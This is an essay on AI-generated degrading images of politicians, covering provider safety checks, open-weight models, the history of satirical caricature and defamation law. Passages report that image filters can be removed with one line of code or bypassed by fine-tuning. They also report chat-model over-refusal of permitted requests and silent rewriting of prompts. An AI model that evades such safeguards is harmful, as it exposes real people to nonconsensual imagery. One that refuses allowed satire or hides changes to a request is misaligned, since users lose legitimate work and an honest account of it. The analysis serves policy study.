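# AI-Generated Degrading Images of Politicians: Satire, Abuse and the Rules of AI Providers

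## Kinds of degrading image and where a generator can stop them

An AI image generator is a program that makes a new picture from a written description, an uploaded photograph, or both. Some generators can draw a well-known politician from the name alone. People have used generators to mock politicians, to show them naked, and to fake evidence against them. The companies that run generators have to choose which of these pictures to produce, and courts and online platforms deal with the ones that circulate. A degrading image, whatever its purpose, lowers the person shown in the eyes of others through sexual display, humiliation or contempt.

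Take an invented politician, Edda Corvin, a transport minister who promised to freeze rail fares and then raised them. Four people each ask a generator for a picture of her:

- **The wallet drawing:** a pen-and-ink Corvin, all jaw and teeth, eats commuters' wallets.
- **The shoe picture:** Corvin, on her hands and knees, licks the shoes of a railway executive.
- **The bedroom picture:** Corvin lies naked in a hotel bed.
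- **The envelope picture:** in what looks like a press photograph, Corvin takes a fat envelope from the executive in a car park. The meeting never happened.

### Three questions about one picture

Judging the four images involves at least three separate questions: whether the image is sexual, whether an ordinary viewer could take it for real, and whether it makes a point about what Corvin has done in office. Ranking the four from harmless to vile and choosing a cutoff therefore doesn't work well.

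The answers vary independently. A cartoon version of the bedroom picture, with the executive under the covers and the new fare table pinned to the headboard, is still sexual, but nobody will take it for a photograph and it now comments on fares. Making the envelope two metres tall removes the deception but keeps the accusation of bribery. The shoe picture makes the same point in watercolour as in a style that passes for a news photo. A realistic nude of Corvin with "AI-generated" stamped across it deceives no one, but it still depicts her naked without her consent.

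*Non-consensual intimate imagery* means nude or sexual images of a person, including synthetic ones, that somebody makes or shares without that person's consent. *Nudification* is the use of AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear undressed. Applying these terms takes some judgement. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs' account of how it tests its image models, describes human labellers who considered, among other things, whether the person was in a state of undress and whether they were still identifiable from the prompt, the uploaded image or general knowledge. General knowledge is usually enough to identify a serving minister.

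A *photorealistic* image is one that an ordinary viewer could take for a photograph. The meaning of "deepfake" is less settled. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes deepfakes as synthetic content of identifiable people that appears entirely authentic. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the word to AI-generated content that shows people doing things they did not do, whether or not it looks real. Read literally, that includes the wallet drawing. The narrower sense is more useful because it separates mockery from deception. In that sense, a deepfake is a *realistic* synthetic or altered image, video or recording of a real person.

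*Satire* is mockery that makes a point about its target's conduct, views or power, and whose maker wants people to recognise it as mockery. *Caricature* is the technique of exaggerating someone's features for comic or critical effect, and it can serve satire or spite. The envelope picture makes a point about Corvin, but its maker wants people to believe it, so it isn't satire. Corvin is also a *public figure*, someone whose office or fame exposes them to more criticism than a private person must accept, though the legal tests vary by country. In US law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove *actual malice*, which means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and has little to do with ill will.

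A degrading image is not necessarily abusive. A caricature that didn't lower Corvin's standing would have failed as criticism. Whether an image is abusive depends on other facts, such as whether she consented to a sexual image, whether the maker presents an invention as fact, and what people then do with the picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the harms of fake content largely by use: releasing it to damage someone's reputation, making it to traumatise them, or threatening to release it unless they pay. The same bedroom picture could be used for all three. The shoe picture is a comment on fares when it appears in a magazine, but sending the same picture to Corvin's daughter forty times in a night is harassment.

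Rules have sometimes blurred this distinction. OpenAI's 2022 content policy listed "mocking" with threatening and bullying in its definition of harassment, which makes every caricature of a living politician harassment. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses that policy's categories to test image editors.

### Where a provider can act

A *safety stack* is the series of checks that a provider runs on a request, on uploaded images and on the finished image. OpenAI has described its own in some detail, and other hosted services have similar checks. A request for a picture of Corvin can be stopped at seven points, with different evidence available at each.

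A provider's **written usage policy** sets out what users may do. Its writers have time to deliberate and can decide in advance that politicians should be open to ridicule, but they have no information about a particular user or picture. The policy also determines how coarse the later checks are. OpenAI tried to block all images of public figures in its DALL·E models. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) replaced that with a finer-grained approach and an opt-out for the people depicted, partly to leave room for satirical and political speech. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at the company, argued at the time that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*.

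**The chat model's refusal.** In ChatGPT, the user types to a chat model, which can call the image tool or decline to. Only at this stage can the user explain what the image is for. One user might say that the cartoon is for a student newspaper, while another's earlier messages may reveal a wish to wreck Corvin's marriage. But the chat model can't verify an explanation, and a liar can give the same one as the cartoonist. It can also only partly predict how realistic the picture will look, because the picture doesn't exist yet. Caution at this stage leads to *over-refusal*, the refusal of requests that the provider's own rules allow. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, adding the chat model's refusals to the automatic blocks stopped a few more violations but also turned away more legitimate requests.

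**Rewriting the prompt.** Image generators often rewrite a user's prompt before the image model receives it. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, told developers in its 2025 documentation that a chat model revises each prompt first, and the responses that OpenAI documents for its image interface include a field for a revised prompt. Rewriting may only add detail, but it can also change what the user gets. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode that OpenAI trained to turn requests that break its rules into safe ones. That seems a good outcome for the bedroom picture, but it could remove the joke from the shoe picture by having Corvin stand politely beside the executive, perhaps without telling the user that anything has changed. Like a refusal, a rewrite depends on inferring the user's purpose from a few lines of text, and it is harder for the user to contest.

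**Checks on uploaded photographs.** If the user supplies a picture, software can inspect it before any editing starts. The classifier that OpenAI described in 2025 labelled each upload as containing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. This helps protect children, but neither the label nor the photograph shows whether an adult such as Corvin agreed to the edit. The software also has to consider the picture and the instruction together, because either can be harmless alone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, lists a combined analysis of image and prompt for this reason. Yang and colleagues found that older Google and OpenAI editors relied heavily on the text, refusing more than four-fifths of harmful instructions but under a quarter of neutral instructions applied to a harmful picture.

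**Checks on the finished image.** A final monitor examines the image before the user receives it. It catches violations that the prompt did not reveal, such as nudity that the prompt never mentioned. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0, the prompt checks and the image checks each caught violations that the other missed. Nudity is easy to detect because it is visible in the image and, as Yang and colleagues point out, developers have had classifiers for it for over a decade. They judge political content more dependent on context and harder to detect from visual features alone. The envelope picture, for example, shows an unremarkable scene of two people and an envelope in a car park. The problem is that the event never took place. A monitor that recognises Corvin and has the prompt can infer that the scene is probably invented, but not whether the word "satire" will appear above the picture.

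OpenAI publishes its results in categories that don't match the three questions very well. The Images 2.5 card has separate rows for sexual and political content, but it puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a leftover group with religious satire and attempts to trick the system. Readers can't tell from the card how the stack treats the envelope picture compared with the wallet drawing.

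A **provenance mark** is metadata or an invisible watermark that records that an image was made or edited with AI. OpenAI attaches both: metadata in the industry format C2PA, and SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. The mark is the only part of the stack that can stay with the picture when it reaches later audiences. It is evidence only of where the picture came from, so satire and fraud from the same generator carry the same mark. It helps most with the envelope picture, does little for the wallet drawing, which nobody mistook for a photograph, and leaves most of the harm from the bedroom picture. Even against deception, the effect may be modest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which visible warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people correctly identified from 10.7% to 21.6%, and it adds that skilled users can remove watermarks.

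**Account bans.** A provider can suspend a user after the fact. By then it may have a history of the user's prompts, which is better evidence of purpose than a single prompt. For example, thirty attempts in one evening to generate nude images of the same minister are hard to explain as innocent. Repetition alone proves little, though, since a daily cartoonist also depicts the same politician many times. A ban doesn't remove images the user has already saved.

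The provider doesn't learn at any point in this sequence who will eventually see the picture, and can do little more than guess from the request. A platform that hosts the post can at least read the caption and the replies.

### Editing a photograph and drawing from a name

Generating an image of Corvin from her name works only if the model learned her face during training, which in practice means only people with many published pictures can be targeted this way. Because the prompt contains her name, the provider can check it against a list of people who have opted out or apply special rules to politicians. Editing a photo doesn't have the same limit, because the user supplies the face. It may belong to a minister, a councillor or a neighbour, and the provider may not know whose it is.

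An edit is also credible because most of the image is genuine. If someone adds an envelope to a real photograph of Corvin greeting the executive, the room, the clothes and the date are all correct, and only a few square centimetres are false. The usual technique is *inpainting*, in which the model regenerates one region and leaves the rest alone. Nudification can work the same way. The instruction for an edit may be as bland as a request to put an envelope in someone's left hand.

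Providers have therefore tended to be stricter about edits. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* required explicit consent for editing an image of any real individual, while noting that its model could often draw a public figure from a text prompt. Requiring consent makes sense for private people and for nudity, but it fits political satire poorly. No minister consents to a photomontage of herself licking shoes, so a provider that strictly enforced the rule would ban satirical photomontages of politicians altogether.

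Users can also teach a model a new face, which blurs the distinction between editing a photograph and generating a new image. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces this to DreamBooth, a 2022 method that needs three to five reference photographs of a person. The model can then place that person in any scene the user describes. The image is new, but it can depict anyone with a few pictures online.

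### Models that run at home

Almost everything so far assumes that the generator runs on the provider's computers. But anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model* (the numbers that training produces) and run it outside the developer's control. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a developer that releases such a model can't monitor its use, trace a harmful picture back to the person who made it, or make sure that images carry a provenance mark. The developer also can't take the model back.

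FLUX.2 [dev], an open-weight image generator and editor from Black Forest Labs, is a fair example because its developer takes more precautions than most. A compressed version runs on a consumer graphics card. According to the model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the licence obliges users to run content filters or review images by hand, and the company may check known deployers at random. The download includes filters and sample watermarking code. But a private user making pictures of Corvin is not a known deployer and can delete the filters. Kamachee and colleagues note that changing one line of code switches off the filter in Stable Diffusion, an earlier open-weight generator. Bans appear in the model card only for people who use the company's own hosted service. No separate chat model screens requests unless the user installs one.

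Yang and colleagues sent the same 5,940 editing requests to Alibaba's hosted Qwen image editor and to a downloaded copy of the open model it is based on. The hosted version blocked a small share of the requests, while the local copy blocked none.

Once a model has been downloaded, the only safeguards that remain are those the developer built into its parameters. Developers can remove nude and pornographic pictures from the training data, then train the finished model further to suppress any such images it still produces. Black Forest Labs reports that this further training cut vulnerabilities to sexual abuse imagery by 77–98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. Civitai, a site where people share modified models, provides some evidence from actual use that filtering the data also helps. Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 variants of Stable Diffusion 1 there with a tag for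 sexual or otherwise explicit content, but only 186 of Stable Diffusion 2, which its developer had trained on filtered data. They note that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may explain part of the gap.

These methods work much better against the bedroom picture than against the envelope picture. A developer can define nudity and filter it out of the training data, but there is no comparable way to filter out false accusations, because a generator can build them from ordinary images of faces, hands and car parks.

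Users can also override built-in limits by *fine-tuning* a model, which means training it further on their own images. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that its evaluation could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants intended to depict identifiable people, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. Making one could take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes. Home users also give up little quality, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that advanced open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones by only several months.

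The remaining place to stop these images is the sites that host the variants. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors and new regulation, Civitai banned models that recreate real people's likenesses. Users archived more than 5,000 of them and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, another hosting site. Kamachee and colleagues report that some stayed available there for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

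## Satire and the tradition of degrading caricature

Most people would call the drawing of Edda Corvin eating commuters' wallets satire, but many would hesitate to say the same of the one in which she licks an executive's shoes. The word matters because people use it as a defence, and someone who calls a picture satire is asking for more latitude than someone who admits they wanted to hurt the minister.

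### What makes a picture satire

A workable definition of satire in pictures of politicians has four parts: a target, a criticism of something the target has done or stands for, an exaggeration that expresses the criticism, and an audience that recognises the exaggeration. The wallet drawing has all four. It criticises Corvin for taking passengers' money after promising not to, and nobody will think she really swallowed a wallet. The shoe picture has all four only if the audience knows about the fares, because otherwise it just shows a woman on her hands and knees.

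Satire differs from other comedy mainly in its criticism. In *A Definition of Satire (And Why a Definition Matters)* (2018), the philosopher Dieter Declercq defines satire as a genre that aims both to critique and to entertain, with neither aim merely serving the other. By critique he means committed moral opposition to a target, backed by some analysis of what is wrong with it. He compares how two comedy shows treated FIFA, football's world governing body, and counts only *Last Week Tonight* as satire. On that show, John Oliver argued that FIFA would take the money from the 2014 World Cup while Brazil bore the cost. The panel on the BBC's *Mock the Week* joked that the name of FIFA's president, Sepp Blatter, sounded like "set platter".

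He treats exaggeration as typical of satire but not essential, which is sensible for novels. But in a realistic picture of a living politician, viewers rely on exaggeration to tell that the scene is invented, so a critical picture without visible exaggeration is close to a false accusation.

*Parody* imitates a known work or format and need not criticise anyone. An *insult* demeans its target without giving a reason and can be hard to tell from satire. In 2016 the German comedian Jan Böhmermann performed a poem that called Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a goatfucker. One publisher defended it as a necessary attack on an undemocratic ruler, while Declercq finds that the pleasure of breaking taboos almost wholly hides any critique. *Propaganda* promotes the interests of a party, a government or a cause. It can also be satire, even when it is vile. Declercq accepts that *Die Brennessel*,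 an antisemitic Nazi magazine, was satire, because its makers were attacking what they believed was a social evil.

### Degrading pictures of rulers since the 1780s

London printshops of the late eighteenth century sold caricatures of ministers and royals, some shown half dressed or on the toilet. James Gillray was the best-known caricaturist. His *Taking Physick* (1792) shows George III and Queen Charlotte emptying their bowels in terror as the prime minister, William Pitt, rushes in with news that someone has shot the king of Sweden. In *Sin, Death, and the Devil*, from the same year, a half-naked, snake-haired queen stands between Pitt and the lord chancellor, her hand hiding Pitt's tiny penis. Gillray was accusing the queen of scheming to force the chancellor out of office, as people suspected she was.

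Some of Gillray's bodily prints had no public point. An essay in the New York Review of Books on Tim Clayton's biography of Gillray describes a caricature from about 1787 of the Countess of Strathmore, drunk, with two cats sucking at her bare breasts. Her estranged husband may have instigated it to turn opinion against her during their divorce. Clayton places this kind of work "at the intersection of blackmail and pornography".

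Gillray's only arrest, in January 1796, was for a milder print. In *The Presentation*, a parody of the visit of the Wise Men, a drunken Prince of Wales staggers in while two opposition politicians kiss his newborn daughter's bottom. The online commentary *The Presentation, or The Wise Men's Offering* suggests that mocking a religious symbol was at least the pretext for the arrest. Laura Gascoigne reports in The Spectator that the authorities dropped the charge after Gillray met George Canning, a young ally of Pitt's. Late in 1797 the government began paying Gillray £200 a year. Canning kept the arrangement quiet because he knew that pro-government satire would carry more weight if nobody could prove who had paid for it.

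The French state was harsher with Honoré Daumier. His *Gargantua* (1831) shows King Louis-Philippe as a giant on a commode. Ragged people give up their last coins, which go up a ramp into his mouth, and well-dressed officials underneath grab what falls. The message, according to UEN Pressbooks' *Honoré Daumier*, is that an insatiable king grows fat at his subjects' expense. Police seized the print and ordered the publisher to destroy the printing stone. At the trial in February 1832, the two sides argued over whether the giant represented the king himself or only his swollen budget, according to The File Room's *Honore Daumier's caricature "Gargantua" censored by French government*. The court convicted Daumier, his publisher and his printer, but only Daumier went to prison. He served two and a half months there and eleven weeks in a mental hospital, where he kept drawing, according to *A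 Melancholic Artist and a Choleric Publisher*.

Charles Philipon, the editor who published much of Daumier's work, drew the king as a pear, a likeness that was harder to prosecute. On trial in November 1831 over a different drawing of the king, he sketched the royal face turning into a pear in four steps and argued that a court that condemned the first sketch would also have to condemn the pear. The court still sentenced him to six months in prison. *Of Pears and Kings* (Mainardi, 2020) describes how pears then spread across the walls of Paris, and how juries declined to convict so often that prosecutors eventually brought only the worst cases. After an attempt on the king's life in 1835, the government ended the pear caricatures by bringing back censorship before publication.

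In South Africa, Jacob Zuma turned to civil suits. In September 2008 the cartoonist Jonathan Shapiro, known as Zapiro, drew Zuma unfastening his trousers in front of Lady Justice while four political allies held her down and urged him on. Zuma was facing corruption charges, and leaders of his party and its allies had been publicly attacking the courts. He had also been tried for rape and acquitted in 2006, according to Mail & Guardian's *Zapiro cartoon* (2012). Zuma sued for R4 million for harm to his reputation and R1 million for harm to his dignity. Dario Milo (2012), who represented the cartoonist, points out that Zuma never complained in his court papers of being called a rapist. He objected to the cartoon's message that he was prepared to abuse the justice system. Zuma, by then president, withdrew the suit on the eve of the trial in October 2012 and offered to pay half the defendants'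 costs. His office still called the cartoon "hurtful and defamatory", according to iMediaEthics' *South African President Drops Libel Lawsuit over Cartoon*.

Earlier that year Zuma had gone to court over Brett Murray's painting *The Spear*, which a Johannesburg gallery exhibited in May 2012. It shows Zuma in the pose of Lenin on a Soviet poster, fully dressed but with his penis hanging out of his open fly. The title alludes to the former armed wing of his party, the African National Congress (ANC). Murray's affidavit, in *Murray Explains Why He Painted “The Spear”* (2012), calls the work a "metaphor for power, greed and patriarchy" and describes liberation heroes who now seemed corrupt. Index on Censorship (2012) reported that the ANC saw the painting as a crude stereotype of African male sexuality. People burned piles of *City Press*, a newspaper that had reproduced it, and a church leader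 said Murray deserved to be stoned to death. On 22 May two men, one after the other, painted over the canvas in the gallery. *South African gallery removes explicit painting of President Zuma* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) reported that Zuma and the gallery settled about a week later.

In August 2016 the American art collective Indecline put up life-size statues of a naked Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, in five US cities. The sculptor gave him a pot belly and no testicles, and the work was titled *The Emperor Has No Balls*. DNAinfo (2016) reported that the group hoped Trump, unlike the statues, would never be "installed" in office. Officials treated the statues as obstructions. KQED reported that San Francisco police cited the missing permit and the crowds spilling into the road, and The Art Newspaper (2016) reported that New York's parks department said it opposed "any unpermitted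 erection in city parks, no matter how small". None of these reports mentions action against the artists.

The animated series *South Park* brought realistic synthetic video into this tradition in July 2025. Its season premiere showed a cartoon Trump in bed with Satan and included a fake public service advertisement in which a lifelike Trump walks through a desert and strips naked. A reverent narrator concludes that his penis is "teeny-tiny, but his love for us is large". The advertisement pointed to a website with the notice "This parody contains synthetic media", Animation Magazine reported. The episode also mocked Paramount, the network's parent company, which had just agreed a $1.5 billion deal with the show's creators, according to Fortune (2025). The White House responded angrily, and co-creator Trey Parker replied, "We're terribly sorry". In August, the show again depicted Trump in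 bed with Satan.

### The argument for humiliating satire

These artists' defenders could appeal to an argument with three premises:

1. Rulers claim dignity as a source of their authority.
2. Ridicule removes that dignity.
3. Polite criticism cannot do the same work.

If all three hold, a society that wants its rulers open to challenge has to let people humiliate them. This idea goes back at least to 1919, when the German writer Kurt Tucholsky, cited by Declercq, argued that satirists are offended idealists who are allowed to go to any lengths to expose malice.

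Some rulers and their prosecutors have treated an insult to the ruler as an attack on his authority. Prosecutors charged Daumier with offending the king's person and with stirring up contempt for his government, as though one led to the other. Hoffmann and Omidi report in *Zuma and his spear* that Zuma first brought the *Spear* case in his capacity as president, although his lawyer retreated from this on the first day in court. But some politicians can do without dignity. When a picture appeared of Canada's prime minister Stephen Harper nude with a dog at his feet, his aides remarked that he was really a cat man. Elected leaders who look ridiculous still have the votes that put them in office, and may even gain more.

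The second premise is the weakest. Louis-Philippe stayed on the throne until 1848, thirteen years after his government suppressed the pear caricatures. Trump won the presidency within three months of the statues' appearance. *The Spear* may even have helped its target. In *The Case of the Spear*, the art historian David Freedberg argues that Zuma was losing ground in his own party when the painting appeared, and that the row set off an outpouring of support for him. Nudity alone doesn't explain the row. Two years earlier, a naked painting of Zuma by the artist Ayanda Mabulu had attracted little attention, and by July 2016 another shock painting of him drew hardly any comment, according to the Mail & Guardian.

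This history can't isolate the effect of satire, and nobody knows how Louis-Philippe would have fared without the pears. But the record fits Declercq's claim, in a shorter essay for Aesthetics for Birds, that satire is "not our strongest weapon for political change" and may do more to help people cope with political realities they can't alter. Ridicule still lets citizens refuse the reverence a ruler demands, even if the ruler loses no power. That is a good reason to protect caricature, but a weaker reason to accept harm to other people, since the political benefit may never come.

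The third premise is stronger. Milo takes several paragraphs to explain what Zuma's allies had said about the courts and how his lawyers had dragged out the corruption case, while Zapiro made the point in one drawing. Mainardi notes that French governments censored pictures more severely than text because they thought pictures appealed more directly to people who read poorly. But the premise shows only that criticism sometimes has to be rude, not that it has to be sexual. The pear humiliated a king for years without nudity. Zapiro drew his own version of *The Spear* with a shower in place of the penis, recalling Zuma's testimony at his rape trial that he had showered after sex to lower his risk of HIV. Zapiro's version is arguably sharper, because the shower refers to something Zuma said, while having a penis is not specific to him.

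One objection is that a sexual motif often carries no criticism. A way to test this is to ask whether removing the motif would also remove the criticism. The Lady Justice cartoon would have no argument without the threatened assault. The Strathmore print had no public conduct to criticise, so removing the bare breasts would remove only its cruelty. The Trump statues are in between. Their title plays on the story of the emperor's new clothes, which gives the nudity a purpose, but the belly and the spider veins are just an older man's body. The *South Park* advertisement does better on this test than a description of it suggests, because much of the joke is on the narrator, who fawns over the president whatever he does. The line about size, taken alone, is an insult. Mainardi finds the same mixture among the pears, many of which were "schoolyard taunts" about the king's looks, while the best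 attacked his greed and broken promises.

Racist and misogynist caricature is a harder problem because it can contain real criticism. People who objected to *The Spear* could agree that Zuma deserved attack. In their view, though, exposing a black president's penis drew on centuries of racist ideas about black men and so degraded millions who had no power. "This is not the president's penis," wrote Gillian Schutte, quoted by Freedberg. Murray, a former anti-apartheid activist, denied that he meant to humiliate anyone, and some black women told Freedberg that the satire was entirely merited. Many other black South Africans felt Murray had gone too far, according to TimesLIVE's *Brett Murray breaks his silence on that 'Spear' painting* (2017). Index on Censorship's *South Africa’s president Zuma drops libel case over “rape” cartoon* (2012) reported that Zapiro's cartoon had a mixed reception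 for similar reasons.

Some protesters said that nobody would ever portray a white man that way. Gillray had already portrayed Pitt that way, and Trump has since become a more famous counterexample. But these examples only partly answer the protesters. A joke about either man's anatomy demeans only him, because there is no comparable history of using such jokes to argue that white men are savages.

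In August 2025, *South Park* showed Kristi Noem, then US homeland security secretary, shooting puppies while a team of beauticians followed her to reattach her face whenever it fell off. "It's so easy to make fun of women for how they look," she said (Fortune, 2025). Her complaint fits the joke about her face, although the writers could answer that they were mocking vanity, and they had been at least as rough with Trump's body. The puppy joke is not about her looks. It refers to her memoir's account of killing the family dog and would make no sense about anyone else.

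The three premises concern rulers. They offer a reason to tolerate the humiliation of a president, but no reason to degrade everyone who shares the president's race or sex. They also don't cover the Countess of Strathmore, who was not a ruler.

### When a machine draws the picture

Satirical artists in Gillray's London tended to work anonymously and to commission, and the drawing that put Philipon on trial was unsigned, but someone still had to print and sell their work. The French court held Philipon responsible as publisher, and Zuma could take a newspaper and a gallery to court. A person who generates a picture at home and posts it from a throwaway account needs none of these intermediaries. If the picture came from a hosted service, the provider is the closest thing left to a publisher.

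An editor also makes an artist justify the work. *South Park*'s creators spent days negotiating with producers over whether they could show Trump's genitals, according to The Guardian's *‘We’re terribly sorry’* (2025). Editors don't guarantee decency, since Gillray's publishers sold plenty of mild pornography, but such negotiations force someone to explain what the nudity is for. A generator can produce a picture in seconds without anyone asking for that explanation. Its user may also leave only a line or two of text as evidence of purpose, whereas Murray could point to decades of political art and the other works in his exhibition.

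When an image no longer looks drawn, its audience may not recognise the exaggeration, which is the fourth part of the definition. Caricaturists of the 1780s copied politicians' heads from official portraits and set them on invented bodies, roughly as a face-swapping program does, but buyers could see that they were looking at a print. Viewers of a photorealistic image have to rely on its context. *South Park* put a cartoon before its clip, an absurd narrator over it and a notice on a website. Someone who reposts ten seconds of the clip without sound removes all three.

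Image generators also benefit satire. Effective cartoons used to require artistic skill, and *Seeing Seeds Beyond Weeds* (Stapleton, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) argues that generators can now help oppressed people caricature their oppressors. It describes an Instagram account called Rupublicans, which used the image generator Midjourney to show politicians who oppose LGBTQ rights dressed in drag. The account's makers wanted to poke fun at those politicians' policies and didn't regard drag as shameful, so the humiliation came from the targets' own views.

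The pear that caricatured King Louis-Philippe was also easy to make, since even a child could draw one on a wall. But everyone in Paris knew it stood for him, so it was no use against anyone else. An image generator without filters will produce a fake nude of a village councillor as readily as one of a head of state. James Gillray had to work each design into a copper plate and then find buyers for the prints, which favoured targets the public already recognised, above all the royal family. A generator removes both the labour and the need to sell, so more of the resulting pictures will show people with little authority.

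## Ridicule, insult and defamation in the courts

If Edda Corvin sued for defamation in the United States, she would almost certainly win nothing over the wallet drawing or the shoe picture, but she might win substantial damages over the envelope picture. In Germany or Portugal, she could also complain that a picture insults her, whether or not anyone believes it, and the shoe picture is more likely to be unlawful there. Much of the difference depends on whether the law protects only her reputation or also her dignity.

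### What defamation requires

Defamation is, roughly, a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Judge Meghan Adams, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware ruling about a chatbot, lists five elements that a plaintiff must show:

1. The statement is defamatory in character.
2. The defendant published it to a third party.
3. It refers to the plaintiff.
4. The third party would understand it as defamatory.
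5. It caused injury.

A picture can be a statement in this sense. The envelope picture amounts to a claim that Corvin took cash from a rail executive in a car park, and once strangers have seen it, the other elements follow fairly easily. If a court sets aside everything in the wallet drawing that no reasonable viewer would believe, such as her eating wallets, only the complaint about fares remains, and that is a fair description of her record. A defamation claim over the drawing therefore fails at the first element, because the drawing contains no false statement of fact that could damage her.

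A court could still treat the bribery accusation in the version with the two-metre envelope as a factual claim, despite the exaggeration.

Public figures in the United States must prove much more to win a defamation case, under a rule that dates from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Supporters of Martin Luther King had placed an advertisement in the newspaper, and it got some details wrong about police conduct in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the commissioner in charge of the city's police, sued although the advertisement didn't name him, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Later rulings extended this requirement to other public figures. The Court reasoned that people who argue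 freely about politics will get some facts wrong, and that they will say less if any error can ruin them.

Actual malice is hard to prove. The plaintiff needs "clear and convincing" evidence, and Adams notes that when the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Circumstantial evidence can be enough, such as a story that is too improbable for a careful person to circulate, or a refusal to correct a known error.

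The rule exists to protect honest mistakes, so it does little to protect someone who fabricates a picture and posts it as news. Whoever typed the prompt for the envelope picture knew that the meeting never happened, and the prompt would be excellent evidence of that. A neighbour who believed the picture and shared it has a much better defence.

But a satirist, like a fraudster, knows that the scene is invented. Gillray knew that the queen had not stood half naked between two ministers. Satire and fraud therefore can't be distinguished by knowledge of falsity, and the outcome for invented scenes depends almost entirely on whether a reasonable viewer would take the picture as fact.

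### Hustler v. Falwell

Jerry Falwell was a television preacher and the founder of the Moral Majority, a conservative political organisation. The US Supreme Court's *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) concerned a page about him in the November 1983 issue of Hustler, a pornographic magazine published by Larry Flynt. The page imitated Campari advertisements in which celebrities talked about their "first time", meaning their first taste of the drink. Under Falwell's name and photograph, Hustler printed an invented interview in which his first time was a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The interview also suggested that he preached only when drunk. Small print at the bottom labelled the page a parody not to be taken seriously, and the table of contents listed it as fiction.

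Falwell sued for libel, invasion of privacy and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The trial judge rejected the privacy claim. The jury found against him on libel because nobody could reasonably understand the page as describing actual facts. It found for him on emotional distress and awarded $100,000 in compensation, plus $50,000 in punitive damages from Flynt and another $50,000 from the magazine. Virginia law allowed damages for emotional distress if the defendants' conduct was intentional or reckless, offended generally accepted standards of decency, and caused severe distress. An appeals court upheld the award.

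Falwell argued that it did not matter whether the page was true or false, because he was suing over his suffering and not his reputation. He said that Flynt had meant to hurt him, that the page was outrageous, and that it had caused him distress. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Court, accepted that most people would find the page "gross and repugnant" but rejected the argument.

Rehnquist began with motive, noting that the Court had already held that the US Constitution protects people who criticise officials out of hatred, since fear of having to defend their motives in court would inhibit debate. If an intention to wound were enough for damages, he argued, political cartoonists would be among the first to pay. They often exploit an unfortunate physical trait or an embarrassing event, and often want to hurt. He cited Thomas Nast's long campaign against William "Boss" Tweed,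 who ran a corrupt political machine in New York, and an early cartoon of George Washington as an ass.

Falwell argued that the Hustler page was far more outrageous than any of these. Rehnquist agreed that it was "at best a distant cousin" of Nast's work, and that public debate would lose little if a principled standard could separate the two, but he doubted that one existed. He was sure that "outrageous" wasn't such a standard, because it would let jurors award damages based on their own tastes and views, or their dislike of a particular expression. The Court therefore held that a public figure can't recover for emotional distress over such a publication without showing that it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice.

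All eight justices who took part agreed on the result. Byron White wrote separately that *Sullivan* had little to do with the case, since the jury had found no assertion of fact. His shorter reasoning shows how much the ruling depends on that finding. Rehnquist's argument needs only the premise that juries can't apply a test of outrageousness without punishing opinions they dislike. It doesn't depend on his claim that cartoons had "undoubtedly" affected political events, which is questionable given how little the pears and statues seem to have achieved.

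The ruling doesn't shelter a fake that people believe. If reasonable viewers would take the envelope picture for a photograph of a real meeting, Corvin can sue for defamation in the ordinary way, and a maker who knew it was false has no obvious answer. (Some legislatures have also passed special laws on deepfakes in elections.)

A realistic picture with a label is a harder case than Hustler's parody, whose label hardly mattered because the story was too absurd to believe without it. With a photorealistic image, the label may be the only sign that the scene is invented, and anyone who reposts the picture can crop it off. The Court did not need to decide how prominent such a label must be, or whether the original maker is responsible for what happens after someone else removes it.

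The Court in *Falwell* also did not consider a realistic nude. The Hustler page printed written sexual claims about Falwell beside an ordinary photograph of his face. Like that parody, a synthetic nude photograph of Corvin marked as AI-generated presents nothing false as fact, and a court could read *Falwell* as barring her suit for distress. But the holding refers to publications "such as the one here at issue", so a court could instead distinguish a picture that displays her body from a joke about her character. Laws on sexual deepfakes mostly avoid the problem by making liability depend on whether the person consented.

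### Dignity against expression in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights gives equal rank to freedom of expression (Article 10) and respect for private life (Article 8), which can protect against a sufficiently serious attack on someone's reputation. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints against states after the national courts have ruled. In a case about satire, it asks whether the penalty or ban was necessary in a democratic society. It weighs factors such as whether the picture states a fact, what it contributes to public debate, how well known the target is, the form and effects of the publication, and the severity of the punishment.

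Other countries' laws can be much broader than American defamation law. In Portugal, it is a crime to express to others an *opinion* that damages a person's honour, whether in words or images.

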